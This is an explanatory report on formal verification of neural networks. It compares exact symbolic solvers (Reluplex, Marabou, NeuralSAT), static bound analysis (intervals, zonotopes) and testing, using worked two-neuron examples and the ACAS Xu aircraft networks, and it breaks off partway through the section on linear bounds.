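# Static, symbolic and dynamic verification of neural networks, and why exact symbolic methods scale poorly with non-linearity

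## What it means to verify a neural network, and three ways to try

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a stated range, including untested ones. It grew out of formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about ordinary software, and researchers disagree about how to do it, as they do in that field. Some solve the network's equations exactly, some compute guaranteed limits on its output without running it, and others run it many times and judge the results.

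### The network and the question

A neural network is a long but simple formula. It takes a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel, say) and passes them through layers. In each layer, every neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write layer $i$ as

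$$z_i = \sigma_i(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $z_{i-1}$ is the list of numbers coming in, $W_i$ the table of weights, $b_i$ the biases and $\sigma_i$ the activation function. The usual choice in this literature is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It looks like a detail, but a stack of weighted sums with nothing in between collapses into a single weighted sum, however many layers it has. Everything interesting that a network can do comes from the activation functions.

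Training fixes the weights, so by the time anybody verifies the network they are constants and nothing about the formula is hidden. The trouble is knowing what to ask of it. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of an animal classifier: writing down in mathematics which pictures show a dog is dauntingly hard, and anyone who managed it would probably not need the network. So people verify requirements that they can write down (whether those are the ones worth proving is a separate argument). A specification consists of a set $\mathcal{X}$ of allowed inputs and a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of acceptable outputs, and the claim to prove about the network $f$ is

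$$x \in \mathcal{X} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}.$$

An allowed input whose output falls outside $\mathcal{Y}$ is a counterexample, and one is enough to sink the claim.

The most popular specification by far is local robustness. It starts from one input $x_0$, such as a photograph the network classifies correctly, and a small number $\epsilon$. The set $\mathcal{X}$ holds every input that differs from $x_0$ by at most $\epsilon$ in each coordinate, and $\mathcal{Y}$ holds every output in which the correct class still has the highest score. One benchmark in the field's annual contest, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), applies this to small colour photographs with $\epsilon = 1/255$. Each of a photograph's 3,072 colour values may then move by at most one step up or down on the usual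 scale of 256. Even counting only the images that an ordinary file can store, this allows up to $3^{3072}$ of them, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

The other standard example comes from aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied a prototype in which 45 small networks of 300 ReLU neurons each stood in for a lookup table of two gigabytes. Every network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and the two speeds. It returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for a weak or strong turn to the left or right, and the advisory with the lowest score wins. One of the rules that Katz and colleagues checked covers an intruder straight ahead and closing:

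- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- the intruder's bearing is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead;
- its heading relative to the drone's is at least 3.10 radians, which is to say almost exactly opposite;
- the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, the intruder at 960 or more.

For every input in that region, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Earlier work to certify the system had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered that insufficient, because the inputs vary continuously and a faulty advisory could occur between any two simulated points.

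Verification tools search for violations of a rule, which confuses newcomers reading the results. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard language for these problems. A typical query lists bounds on the inputs and then a condition on the outputs. By the competition's convention, that condition describes the failure. For the aircraft rule, it would be "the score for clear of conflict is no higher than any of the other four". The tool then searches for an input that meets all the constraints. "Unsatisfiable" means that no such input exists, so the rule holds.

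### Three methods on a five-line program

The three approaches are easier to tell apart on ordinary code. Here is a program whose input $x$ is a whole number from 0 to 9,999:

```
read x
y = 2 * x
if x < 5000: y = y + 2
z = y - 7001
print 100 / z
```

It crashes if $z$ is ever zero. That cannot happen, since $y$ is always even and 7,001 is odd, but a tool has to determine this.

Static analysis examines the text of a program without executing it. The form that matters for networks is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) treats it as the unifying theory of the field. Abstract interpretation replaces the actual values of a variable with a coarser description that is certain to contain them all, most simply an interval. Since $x$ lies in [0, 9999], $y$ lies in [0,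 19998] after the second line. The third line may or may not add 2, so the analysis merges the two possibilities into [0, 20000]. Then $z$ lies in [−7001, 12999]. That interval contains zero, so the analyser issues a warning. The warning is a false alarm, which arises because an interval records the range of a variable but not whether its values are even. Had the fourth line been `z = y + 1`, the same analysis would have put $z$ in [1, 20001] and proved the program safe on all 10,000 inputs.

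Symbolic execution keeps $x$ as a symbol instead of giving it a value. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) describes an engine that stores, for each path through the code, an expression for every variable and a formula recording which way each branch went. At the `if`, the engine forks. On the first path $x < 5000$ and $z = 2x - 6999$; on the second $x \geq 5000$ and $z = 2x - 7001$. The engine passes each case, with the condition $z = 0$, to a constraint solver, typically an SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. Neither case has a solution in whole numbers, so the program is safe, and there is no false alarm. If 7001 is changed to 7002 in the program, the first path gives $2x = 7000$, and the solver returns $x = 3500$, the one input that crashes the program.

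Dynamic testing runs the program on sample inputs. With 7002 in the fourth line, a thousand random inputs will miss the crash about nine times in ten. A test that triggers the crash proves that the bug exists. If none does, the tester knows that those thousand inputs are safe but nothing certain about the other nine thousand. Testing all 10,000 would settle the question here, but this is only practical for small examples. A single four-byte integer already has $2^{32}$ possible values, and a network's inputs are for practical purposes infinite in number.

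| Fourth line | Truth | Interval analysis | Symbolic execution | 1,000 random runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `z = y + 1` | safe | proved safe | proved safe | no crash |
| `z = y - 7001` | safe | false alarm | proved safe | no crash |
| `z = y - 7002` | crashes at 3500 | alarm, without the input | finds 3500 | probably no crash |

### Soundness, completeness and what each method costs

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property. Interval analysis is sound but incomplete. Symbolic execution is both sound and complete if it explores every path and the solver can handle every formula. Testing cannot prove a property unless it covers every input, so treating a clean run of tests as a proof is unsound.

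Terminology varies across the literature. Baldoni and colleagues, who approach verification as a search for bugs, call an analysis sound when it finds all the unsafe inputs and complete when every input it flags is unsafe. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, treats soundness and completeness as properties of a statistical test, in which the hypothesis is that the undesirable event exists and the verifier's answer is the decision. An unsound verifier can then miss a real failure, and an incomplete one can raise a false alarm.

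By Rice's theorem, no tool can decide precisely for every program whether it is correct. Urban and Miné list three ways around this: giving up full automation, handling only some programs, or accepting incompleteness. Plain layered ReLU networks are one of the restricted cases. They have no loops, and Bollig proves that an algorithm can always decide questions of this type about them. A complete verifier is therefore possible in principle, but running time limits it in practice.

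Static analysers raise false alarms, and how many depends heavily on how well the description suits the program. A description that tracked odd and even numbers as well as intervals would have raised no false alarm on the example above. Urban and Miné report that Astrée, an analyser whose designers tailored its abstractions to aircraft control code, handles programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms. Matching that on a new kind of program takes further tailoring.

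Exact methods can run out of time before they reach an answer. One `if` makes two paths, and twenty independent ones make over a million. The formula for a single path can also be hard to solve, and *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey of security applications, names constraint solving as the primary bottleneck. A ReLU is itself an `if` that tests whether a sum is positive, which suggests one reason ordinary tools have trouble with networks. When Katz and colleagues checked a rule about distant, slow intruders on all 45 aircraft networks, they proved it for 41 after about four and a half days of computing and ran out of time on the other four. Those four may still obey the rule, since a timeout neither proves nor disproves it.

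Testing can miss failures, and this is the most awkward of the three methods' drawbacks because a missed failure leaves no trace. After an alarm or a timeout, the engineer at least knows that a question is still open.

The competition's scoring shows how the field ranks these errors. A correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points, enough to cancel fifteen correct ones. Even when an algorithm is sound, its code can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the thirteen tools entered in 2026 gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked the required counterexample.

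### Where the labels overlap

These labels overlap. Classic symbolic execution does not run the program on actual inputs, so many writers count it as a kind of static analysis. Urban and Miné mention it under deductive verification, where the user supplies a formal specification and a solver proves the conditions that follow from it. But "dynamic symbolic execution", also called concolic (from "concrete" and "symbolic"), does run the program. On the example it might start with $x = 8000$, record that this run skipped the addition in the third line, and then have the solver produce an input with $x < 5000$ to exercise the other path. According to Baldoni and colleagues, symbolic execution tools at Microsoft found nearly 30% of the bugs discovered by file fuzzing (feeding a program malformed files) during the development of Windows 7, and other analyses had missed these bugs.

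Network verifiers also combine approaches. The best performers in the 2026 competition compute bounds, as in static analysis. When the bounds are too loose to settle the problem, they split it into cases, as in symbolic methods.

From here on, "symbolic" verification means solving the network's equations exactly, with any solver and as many case splits as needed. "Static" verification means computing guaranteed bounds, which need not be exact, without running the network. "Dynamic" verification means running the network on actual inputs and judging the outputs. A tool that both computes bounds and splits cases is a hybrid.

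### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each anywhere between −1 and 1. It has two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

All the weights are 1 or −1 and all the biases are zero. For $x_1 = 0.25$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, the two sums are 0.75 and −0.25. The second ReLU turns −0.25 into zero, so the output is $y = 0.75$. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) uses the same two neurons as the first layer of a slightly larger teaching example.

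The property to check is that $y$ is at most 2.5 for every allowed input. In the notation above, $\mathcal{X}$ is the square $[-1, 1] \times [-1, 1]$ and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of numbers up to and including 2.5. A counterexample would be any point in the square where $y$ exceeds 2.5.

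## The case for exact symbolic checking

When an exact method finishes, it gives either a proof that the specification holds for every allowed input or a real input that violates it. In the summer-school lectures *Verification of Machine Learning Programs*, Katz (2018) explains that this guarantee is stronger than what testing gives but takes far more computation, and considers the extra computation justified for safety-critical systems such as ACAS Xu. Exact methods also raise no false alarms, and anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

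A robot that navigates using a neural network can get stuck going round in circles. Amir and colleagues looked for such loops with Marabou, an exact verifier. They chained together several copies of the network, one for each time step, and checked whether the last state could equal the first. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that the verifier found loops in cases where gradient-based searches found none, and that researchers have since seen such loops in the real world.

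### Turning a network into constraints

Solvers for linear constraints are old and fast, and they can handle everything in the two-neuron network except its two ReLUs. Call the sums that enter the ReLUs $z_1$ and $z_2$. The search for an input that breaks the rule "$y$ is at most 2.5" then starts from

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \quad y = h_1 + h_2, \quad -1 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1, \quad y \ge 2.5.$$

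(Strictly, a violation needs $y > 2.5$. Linear solvers prefer $\ge$, and showing that $y$ never even reaches 2.5 proves slightly more than the rule asks.)

What is missing is the link between each $z$ and its $h$. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so each $z$ lies between −2 and 2. For a ReLU with that range, an encoding that Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, credit to Tjeng and colleagues adds one variable $a$, which may only be 0 or 1:

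$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le z + 2(1 - a), \qquad h \le 2a.$$

The variable $a$ works as a switch. With $a = 1$, the third constraint becomes $h \le z$, which together with $h \ge z$ forces $h = z$. The fourth becomes $h \le 2$, which is already true. With $a = 0$, the fourth constraint becomes $h \le 0$, so $h = 0$, and $h \ge z$ then requires $z$ to be zero or negative. The third becomes $h \le z + 2$, which is also already true. The constraints therefore allow exactly the two cases of the ReLU, on and off. A problem made of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers is a mixed-integer linear program, and commercial solvers such as Gurobi accept it directly.

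The number 2 in the encoding is a value of a constant $M$, which must be at least as large as the absolute value of any $z$ that can occur. If $M$ were 1 here, the constraints would forbid $h$ from exceeding 1, and the solver could "prove" a rule that the network breaks. A very large $M$ avoids this error but slows the search. Solvers of this kind usually start by letting $a$ take fractional values, and at $z = 0$ the constraints then allow $h$ to be anything up to $M/2$, when the right answer is 0. It therefore helps to compute good bounds on every $z$ first. Good bounds also show that some neurons are stable and need no switch. For example, if $z$ can never be negative, $h$ always equals $z$. Xu and colleagues report that the preprocessing in MIPVerify, the tool of Tjeng and colleagues, shrank the search by an order of magnitude or more.

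This form also lets the solver optimise as well as answer yes or no. For local robustness, the solver minimises the correct class's score minus a rival's over the input region. If the minimum is positive for every rival, the network is robust on that region, and the size of the minimum shows by how much.

SMT solvers write the same two cases as an if-then-else, where $h = z$ if $z \ge 0$ and $h = 0$ otherwise. Either way, the usual encoding needs one binary choice for each unstable neuron. Xu and colleagues found that some of these choices are unnecessary. To find the smallest $y$, for example, the constraints $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$ are enough, because minimising $y$ pushes each $h$ down to the larger of 0 and $z$, which is the ReLU's output. The binary choice matters only when the optimisation pushes $h$ up. Each neuron in the last hidden layer therefore needs its choice for only one of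 the two limits on an output, upper or lower, depending on the sign of its outgoing weight, which halves the number of choices in that layer. Xu and colleagues also prove that, assuming P ≠ NP, the earlier layers allow no such saving. Their encoding on its own cut solving time by up to 34.4% compared with the usual one, but it still needs a binary choice for each unstable neuron in the earlier layers.

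### Solving the two-neuron network

An activation pattern is a setting of all the on/off switches at once. Within a single pattern the network is linear, and a linear solver can find the largest output exactly. Two neurons have four patterns:

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Region of the square | Output $y$ | Largest $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$ | $2x_1$ | 2 |
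| on | off | $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 |
| off | on | $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | 2 |
| off | off | $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ and $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$ | 0 | 0 |

The four regions cover the whole square and $y$ never exceeds 2, so the rule holds. The calculation also shows that 2 is the exact maximum. If the limit were 1.9, the first row would give a counterexample, such as $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, where the output is 2.

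Listing every pattern is impractical for much larger networks. One of the aircraft networks has 300 ReLUs and so $2^{300}$ patterns, a 91-digit number. Many of these are impossible, and a solver can rule out many others in bulk, but Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every exact method is likely to be very slow in some cases. A practical solver has to examine as few patterns as possible.

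### Reluplex: repair first, split only when stuck

Reluplex is named after ReLU and simplex, the classic algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex keeps every equation true but lets variables violate their bounds, then corrects them one at a time. Some variables are free to change, and the equations determine the rest. To change a determined variable, the algorithm swaps it with a free one, which is called a pivot. If a variable is out of bounds and none of the variables it depends on can move in the direction needed to correct it, the constraints have no solution.

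Reluplex also lets the ReLU constraints be violated temporarily, by storing $z$ and $h$ as separate variables so that $h$ can differ from $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. It first corrects any out-of-bounds variables with ordinary simplex steps. Then it picks a violated ReLU constraint and repairs it by changing either $h$ or $z$ so that $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. If a repair pushes another variable out of bounds, Reluplex returns to simplex steps.

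To see this at work, take a rule that the two-neuron network breaks, "$y$ stays below 1.5". The solver looks for an input with $y \ge 1.5$, starting with every variable at zero. One possible run goes as follows:

| Step | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $y$ is below 1.5 |
| Raise $y$, and $h_1$ with it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | $h_1$ should be 0 |
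| Repair the first ReLU by raising $z_1$, and $x_1$ with it | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | $x_1$ is above 1; $h_2$ should be 1.5 |
| Lower $x_1$ to 1 and raise $x_2$ to compensate | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | $h_2$ should be 0.5 |
| Repair the second ReLU by raising $h_2$, and $y$ with it | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | nothing |

The last row is a genuine counterexample, and the solver reached it without ever splitting into cases.

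For the original rule, the solver searches for an input with $y \ge 2.5$. None exists, so no sequence of repairs can succeed. Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on a neuron when its count reaches a threshold, which Katz and colleagues set at five after experiments. Suppose the first neuron reaches it. In the "off" case, $h_1 = 0$, so $y = h_2$. Since $z_2$ is at most 2, $y$ cannot reach 2.5, and the solver can rule out this case without splitting on the second neuron. In the "on" case, the repairs keep failing, and the solver splits on the second neuron too. That leaves $y = 2x_1$ or $y = x_1 + x_2$, both at most 2. The solver has checked three cases instead of four. The saving is trivial here, but on a large network an early contradiction can rule out an enormous number of on/off patterns.

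Katz and colleagues prove the procedure sound and complete. It is complete because the solver can, in the worst case, split on every ReLU, which leaves a finite number of linear problems that simplex can solve. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the program used floating-point numbers for speed, and its checks on accumulated rounding error do not guarantee correct results.

Bound tightening and conflict analysis also mattered a good deal in practice. As the search proceeds, the equations yield tighter bounds on the variables, which can fix a neuron as on or off without a split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, tightened bounds had settled all the others. Conflict analysis traces a contradiction to the split that caused it. If the solver is eight splits deep and finds that the fifth caused the contradiction, it can undo splits six, seven and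 eight together instead of trying their alternatives one by one.

### The 2017 aircraft experiment

Before Reluplex, dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Each ACAS Xu network had 300 neurons in six hidden layers. Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight easy problems involving two of these networks. Each problem was to determine whether a certain output could reach a given value, and each solver had four hours per problem. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 93 seconds on the slowest. Gurobi's logs showed that it was quick whenever it could avoid splitting into cases and timed out whenever it could not. In all eight problems the output could reach the given value, so this comparison tested only the solvers'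 ability to find examples. The main experiment tested their ability to prove that no example exists.

That experiment covered ten rules. The first is the rule about distant, slow intruders, with its four timeouts. The other nine came out like this:

| Situation and rule | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 35 counterexamples, 1 proof | 23 hours |
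| Intruder straight ahead and closing: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 hours |
| Slower intruder straight ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| Intruder at least 12,000 feet away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | ran out of time | – |
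| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |
| Intruder near, previous advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 hours |
| Intruder at least 36,000 feet away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 hours |

Proving the rule about an intruder approaching from straight ahead took about eleven minutes per network, which is reasonable for a safety property that simulation could not establish.

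The eleven-hour counterexample was a real defect, because the network's advice disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already found the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples in the first row were also genuine violations, but Katz and colleagues investigated them and judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so a drone that is already turning may go on turning even when the intruder is far away. The fault was in the rule being checked. "No false alarms" means only that every reported counterexample violates the specification, so people still need to write a good specification.

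Running time also depended heavily on the size of the region. Katz and colleagues tested local robustness around five arbitrary inputs of one network. For one of these inputs, a proof took 6 seconds when each coordinate could move by up to 0.01, and about four hours when it could move by up to 0.1. They also tried to verify global robustness by placing two copies of the network side by side and checking whether any two nearby inputs could produce very different outputs. This doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region, and they managed it only on small networks.

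### Marabou: the same idea with better machinery

Marabou began as a from-scratch rewrite of Reluplex, and version 2.0 replaced Reluplex's repair procedure with DeepSoI. The original procedure repaired ReLUs one at a time, and repairing one could break another. DeepSoI instead adds up the violations of all the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero. In the run above, the total after the first step would be 1.5, the amount by which $h_1$ exceeds its proper value. When the total reaches zero, every ReLU holds and the solver has a counterexample. If the solver cannot reduce the total any further, it splits on the neuron that affects the total most. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms the original procedure.

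Marabou speeds up splitting by adding a variable $s = h - z$, which is never negative, for each ReLU. To fix a neuron as "on", it sets the upper bound of $s$ to zero, and to fix it as "off", it sets the upper bound of $h$ to zero. A split therefore only changes a bound, whereas adding an equation would force simplex to rebuild its whole table. In the team's measurements, this more than halved the simplex engine's running time.

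Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 problems from four applications, giving each problem one processor core and up to an hour. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 megabytes to 57. The gains are large, but the baseline is the team's own older code, and the comparison does not show how much came from DeepSoI and how much from engineering. Some may well have come from static analysis, because Marabou 2.0 recomputes bounds for the whole network at every new state of the search, which makes it a hybrid in this report's terms.

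### NeuralSAT: learning from contradictions

Reluplex and Marabou use contradictions to decide how far to back up. Solvers for pure logic problems have also long recorded the cause of each contradiction as a new rule, so that the search never repeats it. This technique is called conflict-driven clause learning. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) brought it to network verification in a tool called NeuralSAT.

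NeuralSAT gives each neuron a true-or-false variable for "on" and then repeats a loop. It draws whatever conclusions follow from the rules it has so far, checks the current choices against the network's arithmetic, and, if they survive, makes another choice. The arithmetic check uses both a linear solver and computed bounds, and the bounds may also reveal that the choices so far force other neurons on or off. On the two-neuron network and the search for $y \ge 2.5$, a run could go like this:

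1. With no choices made, the bounds on $y$ are too loose to exclude 2.5. NeuralSAT guesses that neuron 1 is off.
2. Then $y = h_2 \le 2$, a contradiction. It records the rule "neuron 1 is on" and withdraws the guess.
3. The new rule turns neuron 1 on, with no guessing. The bounds still do not exclude 2.5, so NeuralSAT guesses that neuron 2 is off.
4. Then $y = x_1 + x_2 \le 2$, another contradiction, and the tool records "neuron 2 is on".
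5. Both neurons are now on by rule, and $y = 2x_1 \le 2$. This is a contradiction with no guess left to withdraw, so no counterexample exists.

So far this only retraces the three cases of Reluplex. Learning starts to pay when a contradiction has a cause that lies far back. Duong and colleagues give an example with five neurons, in which the solver already has four rules:

- if 1 is on, then 2 is on;
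- if 1 is on and 5 is off, then 3 is on;
- if 2 is on, then 4 is on;
- 3 and 4 are never both on.

Suppose the solver's third guess was "5 is off" and its sixth is "1 is on". The first three rules then turn on neurons 2, 3 and 4, which breaks the fourth rule, that 3 and 4 cannot both be on. A simple search would withdraw the sixth guess, then reach the same conflict whenever it tried this combination again. NeuralSAT works backwards from the broken rule, replacing each forced conclusion with whatever forced it. Neuron 3 was on because 1 was on and 5 was off, and 4 was on because of 2, which was on because of 1. This gives a new rule that if 5 is off, then 1 is off. The solver returns directly to the third guess, discards everything after it, and immediately turns neuron 1 off.

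NeuralSAT also occasionally discards its guesses and restarts with a different order of neurons, keeping the rules it has learned. In the experiments, it restarted after 300 branches or 50 seconds, at most three times per problem. Duong and colleagues tested restarts on 60 hard problems about image classifiers, having excluded any that two leading verifiers could solve within 20 seconds. NeuralSAT solved 58 with restarts and 38 without, a gain of 53%. Both versions learned rules, so the gain shows the effect of restarts only when combined with learning. Duong and colleagues argue that restarting without the learned rules would only change the order of the search. This is plausible, but they do not report a run without learning, which would have tested it.

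They also estimate how much a learned rule can save. In a network of $n$ neurons, a rule that involves $c$ of them excludes $2^{n-c}$ patterns. In their largest network, with 62,464 neurons, rules involved 16 neurons on average. A rule of that length excludes $2^{62448}$ of the $2^{62464}$ possible patterns, or one in 65,536. Shorter rules would exclude a larger share.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) adds clause learning to Marabou and looks for short rules, deriving each one from the proof that a case is impossible. Suppose that on the two-neuron network the solver has first turned neuron 2 on and then neuron 1 off. The contradiction comes from adding up $y = h_1 + h_2$, $h_1 \le 0$ and $h_2 \le 2$. Only $h_1 \le 0$ came from a guess, since $h_2 \le 2$ was true from the start. The solver can therefore learn the rule "neuron 1 is on", without including its guess about neuron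 2. An independent checker can also verify the same proofs. *DeepCDCL* (2024) provides some further evidence that learning helps. Its verifier, which also learns from conflicts, was faster than Marabou in most cases on the aircraft networks and on networks that read handwritten digits, especially where the property was true.

On ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT and the 2021 version of Marabou each settled 184 of 186 problems. Marabou failed to run properly on the larger image networks, so NeuralSAT's lead there reflects Marabou's limits as a program as well as the value of learning.

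The biggest gains came a year later, when Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, extended NeuralSAT into VeriStable. VeriStable searches harder for neurons that the choices so far have already made stable, and it explores many branches in parallel. On 51 hard problems about handwritten digits, with 15 minutes for each, NeuralSAT solved 4 and VeriStable solved 48. Adding only the search for stable neurons raised the count from 4 to 6, and adding only parallel search raised it to 14. Adding both raised it to 38, because fixing neurons early leaves a narrower tree for the parallel search to cover. Restarts added the last ten. VeriStable also settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the same 15-minute limit, on a 64-core machine with a modern graphics card. These included the rule about strong turns on which Reluplex had run out of time in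 2017.

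## The case for static analysis with guaranteed bounds

Static analysis can prove a specification without computing the network's exact range of outputs. If the specification for the two-neuron network were "$y$ is at most 3.5", any guaranteed upper bound of 3.5 or less would prove it, even if we didn't know that the true maximum is 2. To find such a bound, static analysis passes the whole set of allowed inputs through the network layer by layer, replacing any set that gets too complicated to store with a simpler one that contains it. If every point in the final set satisfies the specification, so does every real output. A violation may be a false alarm, because the final set can include points that the network never outputs.

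The best precedent comes from flight software. Testing and reviews were struggling to scale there, and Urban and Miné estimate that they took up more than half the cost of software development. In the 2010s, a revision of the aviation standard DO-178C allowed the use of formal proofs. From the tools that engineers then adopted, Urban and Miné infer that safety-critical work needs soundness and automation. Astrée offers both, but it looks for run-time errors such as overflows and invalid memory accesses. Its low number of false alarms shows that a sound approximation can be precise enough for a demanding industry, but doesn't establish that the same is possible for neural networks.

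Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2019), in *AI2*, argued that static analysis can verify neural networks, because networks consist almost entirely of arithmetic and static analysis researchers have decades of experience in describing sets of numbers. One of their examples is a picture of a handwritten 8 with 84 bright pixels, each of which may get brighter independently of the others. With 64-bit numbers for the pixels, this allows more than $10^{1154}$ pictures. In a single pass, their tool AI2 proved that a network classifies all of them as an 8. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) developed another such tool, PyRAT. In *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, they describe abstract interpretation as a way to avoid the heavy computation of SMT and mixed-integer solvers.

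### Intervals

Abstract interpretation uses a family of shapes that a computer can store, called an abstract domain. It also needs a rule for each operation in the network, called an abstract transformer, which takes a shape and returns another that contains every result the operation can produce from points in the first. If each transformer is sound, the analysis of the whole network is sound, however many layers it has. The precision of the resulting bounds depends on which shapes the domain contains.

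Intervals are the coarsest choice in common use. Their rules are short:

$$[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\;b+d], \qquad -[a,b]=[-b,-a], \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}([a,b])=[\max(0,a),\,\max(0,b)].$$

In the two-neuron network, both inputs lie in $[-1,1]$, so $z_1 = x_1+x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1-x_2$ lie in $[-2,2]$. After the ReLUs, $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie in $[0,2]$, so their sum $y$ lies in $[0,4]$. Computing these intervals takes about as much work as running the network twice, once for the lower bounds and once for the upper bounds.

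The bound of 4 is sound but twice the true maximum. $h_1$ reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and $h_2$ reaches 2 only when $x_2$ is −1, so they cannot both reach 2 at once. The bound is loose because separate intervals for $h_1$ and $h_2$ don't record that both depend on the same inputs. Lemesle and colleagues give a simpler example of the same defect. If $x$ lies in $[-1,1]$, interval arithmetic puts $x - x$ in $[-2,2]$, although the answer is always zero.

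### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of shared causes. It writes every value as a centre plus multiples of common "noise symbols" $e_1, e_2, \dots$, each of which can be anything between −1 and 1:

$$x_i = \beta_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, e_j .$$

The value $x_i$ lies within $\sum_j |\alpha_{ij}|$ of its centre $\beta_i$. This form represents weighted sums exactly, so $x - x$ is $e_1 - e_1 = 0$.

For the two-neuron network, $x_1 = e_1$ and $x_2 = e_2$, so $z_1 = e_1 + e_2$ and $z_2 = e_1 - e_2$. Up to here nothing is lost. A ReLU is not a weighted sum, however, and for an unstable neuron the zonotope has to approximate it. With $z$ between −2 and 2, the ReLU's output always lies between the parallel lines $z/2$ and $z/2 + 1$. The analysis can take the line halfway between them and add a fresh symbol for the uncertainty:

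$$h_1 = \tfrac12 z_1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e_3, \qquad h_2 = \tfrac12 z_2 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e_4 .$$

Adding the two gives $y = e_1 + 1 + \tfrac12 e_3 + \tfrac12 e_4$. The symbol $e_2$ cancels, and $y$ lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit improves from 4 to 3, but the lower limit worsens from 0 to −1 because the band between the two lines includes negative values that a ReLU never produces. A tool can compute both descriptions and keep the better limit on each side, and PyRAT combines domains.

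*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepZ, a tool based on zonotope approximations designed for ReLU, tanh and sigmoid. AI2 had used a more generic method, which splits the zonotope at $z = 0$, treats the halves separately and merges the results.

### Linear bounds and backward substitution

A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so the two lines that bound a ReLU must be parallel. DeepPoly and CROWN dropped this restriction. They share much the same core method, which gives each neuron one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound, with slopes that may differ. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presented DeepPoly as abstract interpretation, and *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) developed CROWN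 in the machine-learning literature.

Suppose an unstable neuron's sum $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$. The bounds are

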